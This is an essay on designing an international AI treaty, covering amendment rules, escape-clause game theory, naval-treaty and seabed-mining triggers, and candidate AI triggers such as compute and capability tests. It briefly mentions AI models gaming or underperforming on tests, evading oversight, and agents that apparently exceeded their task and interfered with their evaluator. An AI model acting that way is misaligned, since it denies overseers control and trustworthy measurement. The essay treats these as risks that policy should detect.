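American institutions have already resisted letting treaty rules change without domestic approval. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce as law the later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide. The judges thought that enforcing them would raise serious constitutional questions about giving lawmaking power to an international body. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the president to submit any amendments for its approval. A similar condition on an AI treaty would bring back much of the delay that the drafters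 hoped to avoid.

A legislature can, however, consent in advance. The US Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt, so Congress accepted later cuts before it knew how large they would be. This was fairly safe because adjustments change only the treatment of chemicals already on the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly excludes some matters from the technical procedure, including its rules for inspecting suspected violations at short notice.

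The emergency power in the AI drafts is broader because it extends to the boundaries of restricted research. The Director-General could forbid a line of scientific work overnight, which is hard to call a technical change. A legislature might reasonably approve a range of caps in advance, such as 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, but insist on voting on new research bans itself.

Objection periods give more governments a say in amendments. A ninety-day period is long enough for a parliament to debate a proposal and tell its government to reject it. But if one rejection can stop an amendment, the state that gains most from a surprise can use the period to protect its lead.

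Vetoes protect only the states that hold them. Under the later MIRI draft, the United States and China could together amend any article, including those on withdrawal and on military action to stop dangerous AI projects, and the change would apply to every other member. Scher and colleagues comment that such revisions need substantial support from the parties, but their text requires only the Council's consent. They argue that a small Council can act quickly and that no agreement would work without these two powers. Those are good reasons to give both a veto, but weaker reasons to give the other members no vote. A compromise based on the Montreal Protocol's separate majorities would require both leading powers and a majority of the remaining members to confirm an emergency change. The Director-General would then have 30 days to persuade many more governments.

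## Why can an escape clause keep an agreement alive, and what should using it cost?

An escape clause gives temporary relief to a single government in difficulty, whereas a council that lowers a cap changes the rules for every member. A government might need that relief during a one-round jump in temptation like the one that could break the invented cap. It is hard to set what a government must give up in return, because governments will use the clause all the time if they give up nothing and won't use it at all if they must give up too much.

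### Tariffs and political pressure

The standard model comes from Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. Two countries trade a single good, and each has one firm that makes it. Each government sets a tariff and tries to maximise

W = consumer surplus + γ × the home firm's profits + tariff revenue

The number γ measures how much the firm's profits matter to the government politically. A tariff at home raises those profits and a tariff abroad lowers them, so each government is tempted to protect its own firm while the other keeps its market open. Both governments would do better if both tariffs were low than if both were high, which makes this a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

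Each country gets a new random γ in every round. A flood of cheap imports may drive the firm to lobby harder, or a change in campaign finance rules may give it more influence. Each government knows its own γ for the current round but not its partner's, and neither knows any future value. A government's gain from cheating on a partner that complies, B, rises with γ.

An escape clause gives a government a third option besides complying and cheating. It can raise its tariff as a cheat would, but openly accept a penalty k that both sides fixed when they made the agreement. The partner does not retaliate, and both return to low tariffs in the next round. If a government cheats without accepting the penalty, cooperation ends for good.

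What the government does depends on B, on k and on a ceiling K, which is the price at which it would be indifferent between paying to escape and quitting altogether:

- It complies if B is less than k and no more than K.
- It pays and escapes if B is at least k and k is no more than K.
- It cheats, and cooperation ends, if B and k are both above K.

No court has to collect the penalty, because as long as k is below the ceiling, the government loses less by paying than it would if its partner thought it was cheating. An international institution only has to check whether the government has paid and tell the other governments.

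### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Each government gets 3 in a round if both comply, 1 if both cheat, and 0 if it complies while its partner cheats. A government that cheats while its partner complies gets 4 in an ordinary round and 13 when it faces a surge of political pressure. A surge hits each government independently with probability 0.1 in every round, and the discount factor δ is 0.8.

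Start without an escape clause. A government that cheats in a surge gains 10 at once and then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. One unit in every later round is worth δ/(1 − δ) = 4 today, so the punishment costs it 2 × 4 = 8. That is less than 10, so it cheats. To prevent this, the punishment would have to satisfy

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 10/12 ≈ 0.83

With a discount factor of 0.8, the two governments can cooperate only until the first surge. Each round has a 19 percent chance of a surge in at least one country, so the agreement collapses on average in about the fifth round.

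Now add an escape clause, and let each government escape whenever it has a surge. The payoffs to government A are as follows.

| What happens in the round | Probability | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No surge, both comply | 0.81 | 3 |
| Only A has a surge and escapes | 0.09 | 13 − k |
| Only B has a surge and escapes | 0.09 | 0 |
| Both have a surge and escape | 0.01 | 1 − k |

A's average payoff is 0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × (13 − k) + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × (1 − k), which comes to 3.61 − 0.1k.

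In an ordinary round, escaping brings A an extra 1 whether B complies (4 instead of 3) or escapes (1 instead of 0). If the cost of escaping, k, is less than 1, both governments will therefore escape in every round.

It also has an upper limit. By paying k in a surge, A keeps an agreement worth 3.61 − 0.1k a round, when the alternative is 1 a round for ever. It therefore pays as long as

k ≤ 4 × (3.61 − 0.1k − 1) = 10.44 − 0.4k

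which gives k ≤ 10.44/1.4, or about 7.5. One more check is whether A would rather escape than comply in a surge. It expects to gain 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 by escaping, which is more than any price in this range.

The next table shows how the price affects the agreement. The averages give less weight to later rounds, in line with the discount factor.

| Cost of escaping | What the governments do | Average payoff |
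|---|---|---|
| 0 | Escape in every round | 1.00 |
| 1 | Escape only in surges | 3.51 |
| 4 | Escape only in surges | 3.21 |
| 7 | Escape only in surges | 2.91 |
| 8 or more, or no clause | Comply until the first surge, then quit | 2.48 |

In this model, the best penalty is the lowest one that stops routine use. Anything higher is wasteful, because nobody receives what the escaping government gives up. In the trade model itself, pressure can take many values between calm and crisis, so a slightly higher penalty always prevents a few more escapes. Two identical governments would choose the penalty k that gives them the highest expected payoff, or the ceiling K if that k exceeds it.

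The payoffs in this example favour the escape clause. When one side escapes in a surge, it gains 10 and the other loses 3, so at a price of 1 the governments average more than the 3 they would get by always complying. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the cooperative tariffs already maximise the two governments' combined welfare, so an escape lowers the total, and the clause is worth having only because it prevents a collapse. If each escape in our example instead made the partner lose 12, the average would fall to 2.8 − 0.1k, and the price would have to lie between 1.9 and about 5.1. The lower limit rises because a government may now escape in an ordinary round only out of fear that its partner is about to.

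Rosendorff and Milner also go too far in concluding that an escape clause can sustain cooperation at any discount factor, however low, if k is no higher than K. They count a penalized escape as cooperation, so a clause that both sides used in every round would qualify. Their proof also discounts the future without cooperation by one round more than the future with it, which exaggerates the value of cooperation. In the example, the discount factor must be at least about 0.28 for a penalty to both stop routine use and prevent exit, which is still a large improvement on 0.83.

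### Too cheap or too dear

Rosendorff and Milner describe the choice of k, the penalty for using the escape clause, as a trade-off between rigidity and stability. If the penalty is very low, no government ever has a reason to leave, but the agreement hardly changes what governments do. A very high penalty makes the agreement look strict, and it works well until the first severe shock, when a government that can't bear the penalty withdraws from the agreement instead.

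Their evidence on easy exits is that firms and governments prefer them. An American industry hurt by imports could ask for protection under the escape clause in US trade law, or it could allege that foreigners were selling at unfairly low prices or receiving subsidies. The escape clause was more burdensome for the government, since exporters could demand compensation. Petitions under it never averaged more than 11 a year, while the other two kinds peaked at an average of 92 a year in the early 1980s. The economists who compiled these figures thought that firms avoided the escape clause because their petitions were less likely to succeed. Rosendorff and Milner reply that the petitions failed because granting them was so burdensome. On either explanation, making one exit harder to use does little if an easier one remains available.

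The European Exchange Rate Mechanism, whose members kept their currencies within agreed bands, has been cited as an example of an escape clause that became too hard to use. A government could negotiate a new rate, but the conditions became stricter as monetary union approached, and in 1992 Britain and Italy left. This fits the idea that members leave an agreement when its escape clause is too hard to use, but high German interest rates and heavy speculation were also driving the two currencies down, so it is hard to tell how much the stricter conditions mattered.

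In a more recent example, Goldstein and Sykes (2025) argue in *The Perils of Institutional Rigidity* that the United States has in effect left the WTO without formally withdrawing. It ignores its tariff commitments and has disabled the WTO's appeals body by blocking the appointment of judges. Goldstein and Sykes blame rules that could not adjust to political shocks. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's looser predecessor, governments could bend the rules to placate powerful groups at home while remaining committed to the system as a whole.

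In *Stability and Rigidity*, Rosendorff (2005) had interpreted the same institution in the opposite way. He argued that the WTO's new dispute procedure gave governments more opportunities to suspend their obligations under pressure, which reduced cooperation in each round but made a complete breakdown less likely. The American case counts against that prediction, but an escape clause that was easier to use would not necessarily have kept the United States in. Goldstein and Sykes consider temporary protection of little use against China's long-term industrial policy, so the pressure on Washington was not short-lived.

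### Shorter punishments

Downs and Rocke's earlier answer to the same problem, in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), involves no fee. They also assume that leaders occasionally face intense demands for protection, but in their model the injured side responds to a violation by withdrawing cooperation for a limited number of rounds, after which both sides resume. They use this model to explain GATT's weak enforcement. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that leaders want penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they badly need to, because they know they may be the next to need it.

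This works quite well in the example. Suppose that after any violation both governments cheat for one round and then start again. The threat deters cheating in ordinary rounds, though not in surges, and the average payoff is 3.27, well above the 2.48 they get if the first surge ends cooperation for good. An escape clause does better still if the fee for using it is less than about 3.4. A suspended round lowers the payoffs of both the violator and the injured party from 3 to 1, whereas only the government that uses the clause bears the fee.

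Lighter punishment also limits how much an agreement can require. Downs and colleagues use a tariff model without surges, in which each country would charge a 100 percent tariff if there were no treaty. A punishment of two rounds is enough to support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even endless punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. Downs and colleagues also raise the possibility of admitting only states that will seldom need to defect, so that the members can set stricter terms and enforce them.

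An escape clause lets the parties keep the threat of permanent punishment for any party that breaks the terms without paying to use the clause, which is why Rosendorff and Milner expect it to deepen cooperation. But someone has to verify the payment. Short punishments don't require that verification, but they give an honest government no way to show that it intends to return to compliance.

### Three ways to charge for an escape

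It matters what a government gives up to use an escape clause, because other governments can see only part of its difficulties. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study a trade agreement with one maximum tariff for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times. Only the government knows how much pressure it is under. If it gives up nothing by moving to the higher limit, it will claim that times are exceptional whenever it wants a higher tariff, and the lower limit stops mattering. They prove that the agreement is then no better than one with a single limit.

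They then examine three ways to make using the escape clause costly. The first requires a government that uses it to charge exactly the higher tariff. If that tariff is high enough, a government under mild pressure won't use the clause, because the tariff would hurt its own consumers too much.

The second is a payment to the partner, which in the example is clearly better than a fee that nobody receives. Each government collects what the other pays, so both average 3.61 whatever the price, and the highest workable price rises from about 7.5 to 9.1. Bagwell and Staiger go further and let the payment increase with the tariff. Governments that are patient enough can then set the tariffs that maximise their combined welfare in every round.

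The third is a waiting period, during which a government that has just escaped may not do so again. The government gives up a future option instead of paying money. In the example, a wait of one round would be too short, because the right to escape in the next round is worth at most 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8, less than the 1 that a government gains by escaping in an ordinary round. A longer wait would deter routine use, but a government that had a second surge before the wait ended could not lawfully escape.

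### What has to be true for this to work

All these results assume that the game continues unchanged after an escape. This is reasonable for many tariffs, which a government can raise for a year and then lower, but less reasonable for weapons. Rosendorff and Milner note that the main Cold War arms control treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, had no clause for temporary suspension. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic demands over arms than over trade, partly because the military, the group most affected, often helps to negotiate. Another explanation is that a state that tests a missile during a suspension keeps what it has learned. If an escape in the example also brought an extra 0.5 in every later round, escaping in an ordinary round would be worth 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the smallest penalty that stopped routine use would triple.

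The partner must also be able to see the payment. If it noticed a missing payment only half the time, a government in a surge would risk only half as much by not paying, and the most it would pay would fall from about 7.5 to about 4.4. Weaker monitoring therefore lowers the price an agreement can set for using the clause. Payments that are public by nature, such as a tariff cut on another product, are easier to monitor.

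Governments have to agree on the cost of using the clause before they know which of them will need it first. Once a surge has begun, the government facing it wants a low cost and its partner wants a high one. Even when the cost is set in advance, the bargain in Rosendorff and Milner's model is simple only because the two countries are identical. They acknowledge that a government easily captured by lobbies would want a lower cost than one that can absorb shocks, but they leave that negotiation for later work.

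This gap also weakens their claim that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, which they offer as a partial answer to Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over terms they expect to last. A state that can escape a bad result has less reason to hold out at the start, and one that cannot predict who will need relief has less to fight over. This is plausible, but the proof shows only that an escape clause lets less patient governments cooperate. It includes no delay or haggling over shares, and two unequal states might hold out over k instead.

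Finally, the model draws each country's shocks independently. Rosendorff and Milner say in a footnote, without proof, that correlated shocks would not change their central result, which is that governments under intense pressure can use an escape clause to leave temporarily while their partners tolerate it. By correlated shocks they mean ones that hit both countries at once, such as a jump in the price of an input.

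The example supports the claim but shows that such shocks make the clause less valuable. Suppose that surges always hit both governments together and that escaping costs 1. In a surge both escape, and each gets 1 − 1 = 0. The average is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, compared with 2.29 without a clause. The clause therefore raises the average by 0.41, compared with 1.03 when surges are independent. The cost also can't usefully exceed 1, because escaping alongside a partner brings a government only 1 before the cost is subtracted, and neither would accept a higher cost if it expected the other to escape too.

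The footnote does not cover shocks that last. The model gives each government a new γ in every round, so a bad year does not affect the next one. If A's temptation stayed at 10, A would pay and escape in every round. B would get 0 each time it complied, so it would do better to leave and get 1. An escape clause therefore needs a limit on how long or how often a government can use it, after which the parties have to negotiate new terms or end the agreement.

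## Which events should trigger a review or an escape?

An agreement can keep governments from using an escape clause all the time by making them give something up in return, or by allowing relief only after a specified event, known as a trigger. A trigger works if the parties can tell that the event has happened and have agreed what follows from it. Naval powers in the 1930s struggled to prove that their trigger had occurred, and the countries that regulate deep-sea mining never agreed what should happen after theirs.

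### Battleships and the escalator clause

The Washington Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Under the text reproduced on ibiblio, a party could call a conference if it thought a change of circumstances had affected its naval security, and the United States had to arrange another after eight years to consider technical developments. The treaty was to last through 1936 and then continue until two years after any one party gave notice, which would end it for all five.

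On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it was ending the treaty, and Hull announced this the same day (*Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, 1934). Notice given two days later would have been too late to end the treaty in 1936. In his covering note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the ambassador explained that Japan was withdrawing because it wanted to abolish the ratios. A conference could have discussed the ratios, but the other powers would have had to agree to any change.

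A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, also limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy stayed out of that part, so the three powers that accepted it needed protection against outsiders. Article 21 (in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) became known as the escalator clause. If a party thought that an outsider's new ships had materially affected its security, it could exceed its limits after telling the other two by how much and why. The other two could then increase their fleets proportionately in the same kinds of ship.

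The three powers used the clause in 1936, mostly to keep old ships. Britain announced in July that it would retain 40,000 tons of destroyers above its limit. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reports that the United States "very reluctantly" did the same and Japan followed with destroyers and submarines. *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* shows that Hull had asked Britain in June to use Article 21 and had reserved the American right to match it.

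Japan wanted to keep 15,598 tons of submarines, which a British official did not find very alarming (Bingham, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*). In December American officials accepted Japan as "sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines, as long as it invoked Article 21 (Turner and Dooman, *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*). Japan cited the needs of national defence and did not mention the ships of any country outside the treaty. It formally invoked the clause on 28 December, as the Evening Post's *Escalator Clause* (1936) reported, three days before the limits expired. The trigger had become a formality that made each government announce its excess openly but did not restrain anyone.

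The United States, Britain and France signed another treaty in London in 1936, without Japan. It capped battleships at 35,000 tons and had more precise triggers, which are set out in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

| Clause | Event | Wait | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, Article 21 | An outsider's new ships affect a party's security, in its own opinion | None | The party exceeds its limits by a stated amount, and others match it |
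| 1936, Article 4 | A Washington Treaty power fails to accept 14-inch guns by 1 April 1937 | None | The limit rises to 16 inches for everyone |
| 1936, Article 25 | An outsider authorises, builds or acquires a ship beyond the limits | Three months | Parties may exceed the limits on ships and guns until the treaty ends |
| 1936, Article 26 | Any other change affects a party's security, in its own opinion | Three months | The party may alter its building programme for the current year |

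Under Article 4, the limit on gun size rose when Japan did not accept the smaller guns. Nobody disputed the change, because everyone could see that Japan had not agreed.

Article 25 was much harder to use. By early 1938 Japan was reported to be building battleships above the limit, but Tokyo refused to confirm or deny the reports. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, thought the United States could not certify that such ships existed and should use Article 26 instead (Moffat, in *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)*). On 8 March Hull conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" (Hull, 1938, in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). Washington could meet the conditions of Article 26, but as worded it let a party change only its annual programme, and the US Navy wanted bigger ships.

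The governments solved the problem by treating Japan's silence as evidence that the reports were true. Later that month, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed to say that Japan's refusal left no choice but to accept the reports. The British note, summarised in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, made the same argument. Japanese naval circles replied that a weaker navy needed secrecy, and that larger American ships would force Japan to build larger ones too.

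The inference was correct. Japan had ordered the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons, in March 1937 and started building it in November. The event named in Article 25 had therefore occurred a year before anyone invoked the clause.

The three months of consultation were useful because they produced a looser limit on size, when the escape could have ended the limit altogether. Hull had wanted no upper limit, but on 30 June the three governments agreed on 45,000 tons. According to Hansard (1938), this was higher than Britain wanted and the lowest figure on which they could agree. Britain also said that it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being. The new limit lasted until the Second World War began the next year, but it was 19,000 tons below *Yamato* because the parties knew that Japan had probably passed the old limit but didn't know by how much.

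A three-month wait mattered little when a battleship took four years to build. If the trend METR currently measures continued, the length of the tasks an unrestrained rival's AI could complete (its "time horizon") would grow about 1.8-fold in the same three months.

### A deadline for mining the deep sea

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Under a 1994 agreement, a member whose company intends to apply for a mining permit can ask the Authority's council to finish its mining rules within two years. If the council misses the deadline, it must still consider and provisionally approve an application under whatever rules exist.

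The Pacific state of Nauru invoked this two-year rule in 2021 on behalf of NORI, a subsidiary of the Canadian mining firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed in July 2023 without agreed rules. Members disagreed about whether the council would then have to approve an application or could reject it, and the company did not immediately submit one. The council set a new target of 2025 but missed it.

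In July 2026 the council delayed the rules again (Eco-Business, *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*), and the Authority's annual session closed without agreement (dpa-AFX, *Tiefseebergbau*, 2026). More than 40 governments now support a moratorium, according to campaigners (Center for Biological Diversity, *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium*, 2026). NORI and another contractor, TOML, have taken the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls these the chamber's first contentious proceedings.

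Meanwhile the United States, which never joined the underlying convention, has begun to license commercial mining under its own law. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law still obliges the country to prevent pollution and assess environmental effects. Even so, the members can no longer delay mining just by failing to agree.

Nobody could dispute that this trigger had been met, because it required only a letter from one member. But the consequence was unclear, because supporters of mining read the text as a promise of approval and opponents read it as a duty to consider. The deadline therefore put pressure on the council, but neither side knew what it would lose if the council missed it. The Iran snapback, by contrast, specified what would happen when its 30 days ran out.

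### Agreeing when to brake

The naval triggers loosened limits, but an AI agreement could also use triggers to tighten them, as Wagman (2026) proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, starts from the premise that neither country will slow down if it suspects the other of racing ahead in secret. The two countries are also unlikely to agree soon on surveillance, military uses or the values AI should serve. But neither gains from losing control of AI that can copy itself, build its own successors, evade oversight or help cause a biological or cyber catastrophe.

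Wagman would therefore have them negotiate when to brake and leave aside how fast AI should normally move. They would choose early warning signs in advance, such as:

- rapid growth in how much AI research AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by AI to manipulate its tests
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in computing power
- practices that make AI systems harder for people to monitor

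If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified work would slow or stop before anyone developed that capability. Wagman considers this more realistic than a permanent limit on the pace of AI progress. It requires no sacrifice until something goes wrong, and a government can accept it without deciding how much AI progress is desirable in general.

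The parties would have to define "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" with numbers. A state that expects to lead will want high thresholds, so negotiating them would reopen part of the argument about speed. The parties would also have to measure whether safeguards were keeping up, which is at least as hard as measuring capabilities.

A brake should nevertheless need less evidence than an escape. Let p be the probability that the event is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real event. Acting is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

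p > F/(F + M)

Suppose that missing a real event does 50 units of harm. If a mistaken brake causes only a two-month delay, which does 1 unit of harm, the parties should brake once p, the probability that the event is real, exceeds 1/51, or about 2 percent. If a mistaken escape starts a race that also does 50 units of harm, they should escape only if p exceeds 50 percent. The evidence in March 1938 would easily have justified a brake, but it gave weaker support for an escape.

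States also have different incentives to misrepresent these events. A state that wants to exceed a limit will exaggerate the event that would allow it to, while a state whose laboratories are ahead will deny the event that would require them to stop.

### Five triggers for AI

The table compares five events that an AI agreement could use.

| Trigger | What is measured, and by whom | How to game it | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
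|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in a run, by inspectors with access to data centres | Split the run, or move work to stages that do not count | Harmless projects wait for approval | A cheap new method goes unnoticed |
| Measured capability | Scores on secret tests, by independent evaluators | Hide the best model, or train it to underperform | Work stops over a harmless skill | A dangerous skill was not on the test |
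| AI's share of AI research | How much AI speeds up a laboratory, by evaluators inside it | Withhold records, or redefine AI's contribution | Ordinary progress slows | AI improves faster than governments can respond |
| Serious incident | Harm or loss of control, by developers and victims | Hide an incident, or stage one | Work stops over an ordinary software fault | The next incident is worse |
| Outsider catching up | Chips, power and construction abroad, by intelligence agencies | Exaggerate the outsider's progress, or secretly help it | Members race against nobody | Members lose their lead by keeping the rules |

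Compute is the only one of these that inspectors can measure directly before a model exists. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe it as an "initial filter" for risky models. They found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference, so experts disagree widely about how many false alarms to accept. Experts also disagree about whether to count computation that developers use after the main training run, and a laboratory could exploit any stage left out. One proposal is for states to review the threshold at least once a year to keep up with better algorithms, while other researchers suggest every couple of months.

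Capability tests measure something closer to what governments care about, but they can go out of date just as quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every task and leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. If states had set a threshold of 50 percent that spring, expecting it to last for years, a model would have passed it before their first annual review.

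The same model scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. If the trigger had been a score of 80 percent, the choice of setup would have decided whether it was met. An agreement should count the best result anyone can get, since that is closer to what the developer could get the model to do. Once a model scores 100 percent, the test can't measure further progress.

A high score does not prove danger either. Scholefield and colleagues explain that a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon, whereas one that fails such a test probably can't. Capability scores are therefore better for ruling out danger than for confirming it, as long as nobody has trained the model to fail.

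Some developers would prefer one general measure to many separate tests. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the yardstick (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i, then over N words

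perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower is better, and perplexity has no upper limit.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. For example, a laboratory can reward a model for writing programs that work, and the model may become a far better programmer without predicting ordinary text any better. A treaty based on perplexity alone would not detect this improvement. Perplexity could still be useful as one measure among several, especially for spotting a jump in the first stage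 of training.

Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research comes closer to measuring the danger that worries Wagman most. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this acceleration, which applies whether the company observes it or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

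Acting on a forecast gives earlier warning, but a rival government can't verify the forecast. Five days before, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster. The Chinese government would probably not accept such an assessment from an American company, nor would the American government accept one from a Chinese company. Amodei wants American law to require embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, one of the principles reviewed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That would help an American regulator, but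 an international trigger would need evaluators whom both governments trusted.

Incidents are easier for politicians and the public to understand. According to Wagman, OpenAI's agents went beyond their task in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. But an incident trigger depends on somebody reporting the incident, and the Australian authorities did not hear of theirs for about three months. Of the five triggers, it also gives the latest warning, because the harm has already begun. A sensible agreement would require reports of even minor incidents within days and reserve automatic pauses for defined events, such as a model running on computers its developer does not control.

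An outsider approaching the cap is the trigger closest to the naval precedent. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned at gigawatt scale would take 12 months. A trigger based on the start of construction would give members at least a few months to respond, while one based on the finished model would give them none. Finke uses the four-month figure to set the notice period for withdrawal, but it would work equally well as a deadline for members to agree on a joint response.

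Members could also create grounds for escape themselves by helping a non-member exceed the limit. The 1936 treaty forbade parties from building oversized ships in their own shipyards for anyone, and from giving or selling their warships to foreign navies. An AI agreement would need similar rules against renting data centres or transferring trained models to non-members. Otherwise a laboratory could provide such help and then ask its own government to invoke the escape clause.

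### Combining the signs

None of the five signs is reliable alone, but the parties could use them together. Suppose each of three signs gives a false alarm in 10 percent of calm quarters and catches 70 percent of real dangers, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in a calm quarter | Chance of catching a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sign | 27% | 97% |
| Two of three | 3% | 78% |
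| All three | 0.1% | 34% |

The parties could hold a review when one sign appeared and brake when two did. An unnecessary review wastes only a few days, so the parties can tolerate frequent false alarms at that stage. Assuming that the three measurements are independent is optimistic, however, because one secret project could evade them all.

### A sample trigger and a surprise

The two states in the invented case could write a brake against a sudden acceleration in AI research as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

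- **Measurement:** Every month, inspectors from both states give each laboratory's most capable model, released or not, a new set of secret AI research tasks. They use the best setup they know of and estimate the model's time horizon.
- **Threshold:** The longest horizon in either state is more than four times as long as it was three months earlier.
- **Confirmation:** A second team repeats the test with different tasks within 14 days. If a laboratory refuses access, the result counts as confirmed.
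- **Automatic consequence:** From the first result, neither state may start a training run above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the cap. The ban ends if the second team does not confirm the result. Otherwise it lasts 90 days, and either state can extend it once for another 90.

At METR's current rate, the horizon would grow 1.8-fold in three months, so requiring a fourfold rise leaves room for measurement error. The rule on refused access addresses what happened in 1938, when Japan's silence left the parties arguing about evidence. The ban starts before confirmation because a mistaken 14-day pause does little harm. A state that gains from the acceleration can't end the ban by stalling, at least for the first 180 days.

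A laboratory could still evade the threshold by revealing its progress gradually. A horizon that grew 3.9-fold every quarter would be 231 times as long after a year without crossing it. The states would also need a threshold for growth over 12 months, perhaps 30-fold, which is about three times the growth expected on the current trend.

Suppose a laboratory discovers how to organise 10,000 copies of an existing model into an effective research team. It trains nothing new and keeps the method secret. The inspectors test a single copy, the best setup they know of, and find that its time horizon has not changed, so the trigger does not go off.

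If an employee told the inspectors about the method, the horizon might jump tenfold with the right setup, automatically triggering the ban on large training runs. That would be the wrong response, because the 10,000 copies are already trained and could keep designing their successor throughout the ban.

The states could fix this gap by limiting the computation that laboratories use for AI research, whether they are training models or running them, but the next unexpected development would expose another gap. A more general solution could follow the 1936 treaty, which paired a narrow trigger for strong relief with a broad trigger for weak relief. Here, the broad trigger could let either state demand a meeting within a week and a 14-day freeze on the largest AI research projects in both countries, without having to prove anything. To discourage routine use, each state could do this only once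 a year. A state that was behind might use its freeze just to slow the leader, but it would gain at most two weeks and would have to stop its own largest projects too.

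## Who judges an escape, and what is owed to the other parties?

The 14-day freeze needs no judge because it is short and stops both sides. A state that wants to train above the cap for a year is asking for much more. It might want a larger model to defend itself against systems that a new method has made cheap to build. Its partner will ask who decided that this reason was good enough and what it will get in return. Trade negotiators have worked on both questions for nearly eighty years, and their answers have changed.

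### Felt hats and unforeseen developments

Article XIX of GATT, the 1947 trade agreement, lets a government raise a trade barrier it had promised to keep low. It may do so if unforeseen developments and the promise itself have led to a surge of imports that causes or threatens "serious injury" to domestic producers. The government must give notice and consult the exporting countries, although in critical circumstances it can act first and consult immediately afterwards. If the talks fail, it may still go ahead. Unless the parties as a whole disapprove, the exporters may then suspend "substantially equivalent concessions" by raising their own barriers to do about as much harm.

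In an early case, Czechoslovakia complained after the United States withdrew a tariff concession on women's fur felt hats. The WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products* reproduces the findings of the working party that examined the complaint in 1950 and 1951. All its members except the United States agreed that a development was unforeseen if the negotiators could not reasonably have been expected to foresee it. A change in hat styles did not qualify, but the American negotiators of 1947 could not have been expected to foresee how strongly this change would affect competition, so the United States had met the condition. The evidence of serious injury was inconclusive, and the working party gave the United States the benefit of the doubt. Czechoslovakia lost because it could not show that there was no serious injury.

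A surprised state can meet this test much more easily than the one the International Court of Justice applied to the Danube dams. Hungary lost that case partly because the treaty had allowed for new environmental knowledge in general. In the hat case, the size of the change mattered even though changes of that kind were familiar. If training came to need a hundredth of the resources, a state could probably rely on an escape clause worded like Article XIX, even though a plea of changed circumstances would fail.

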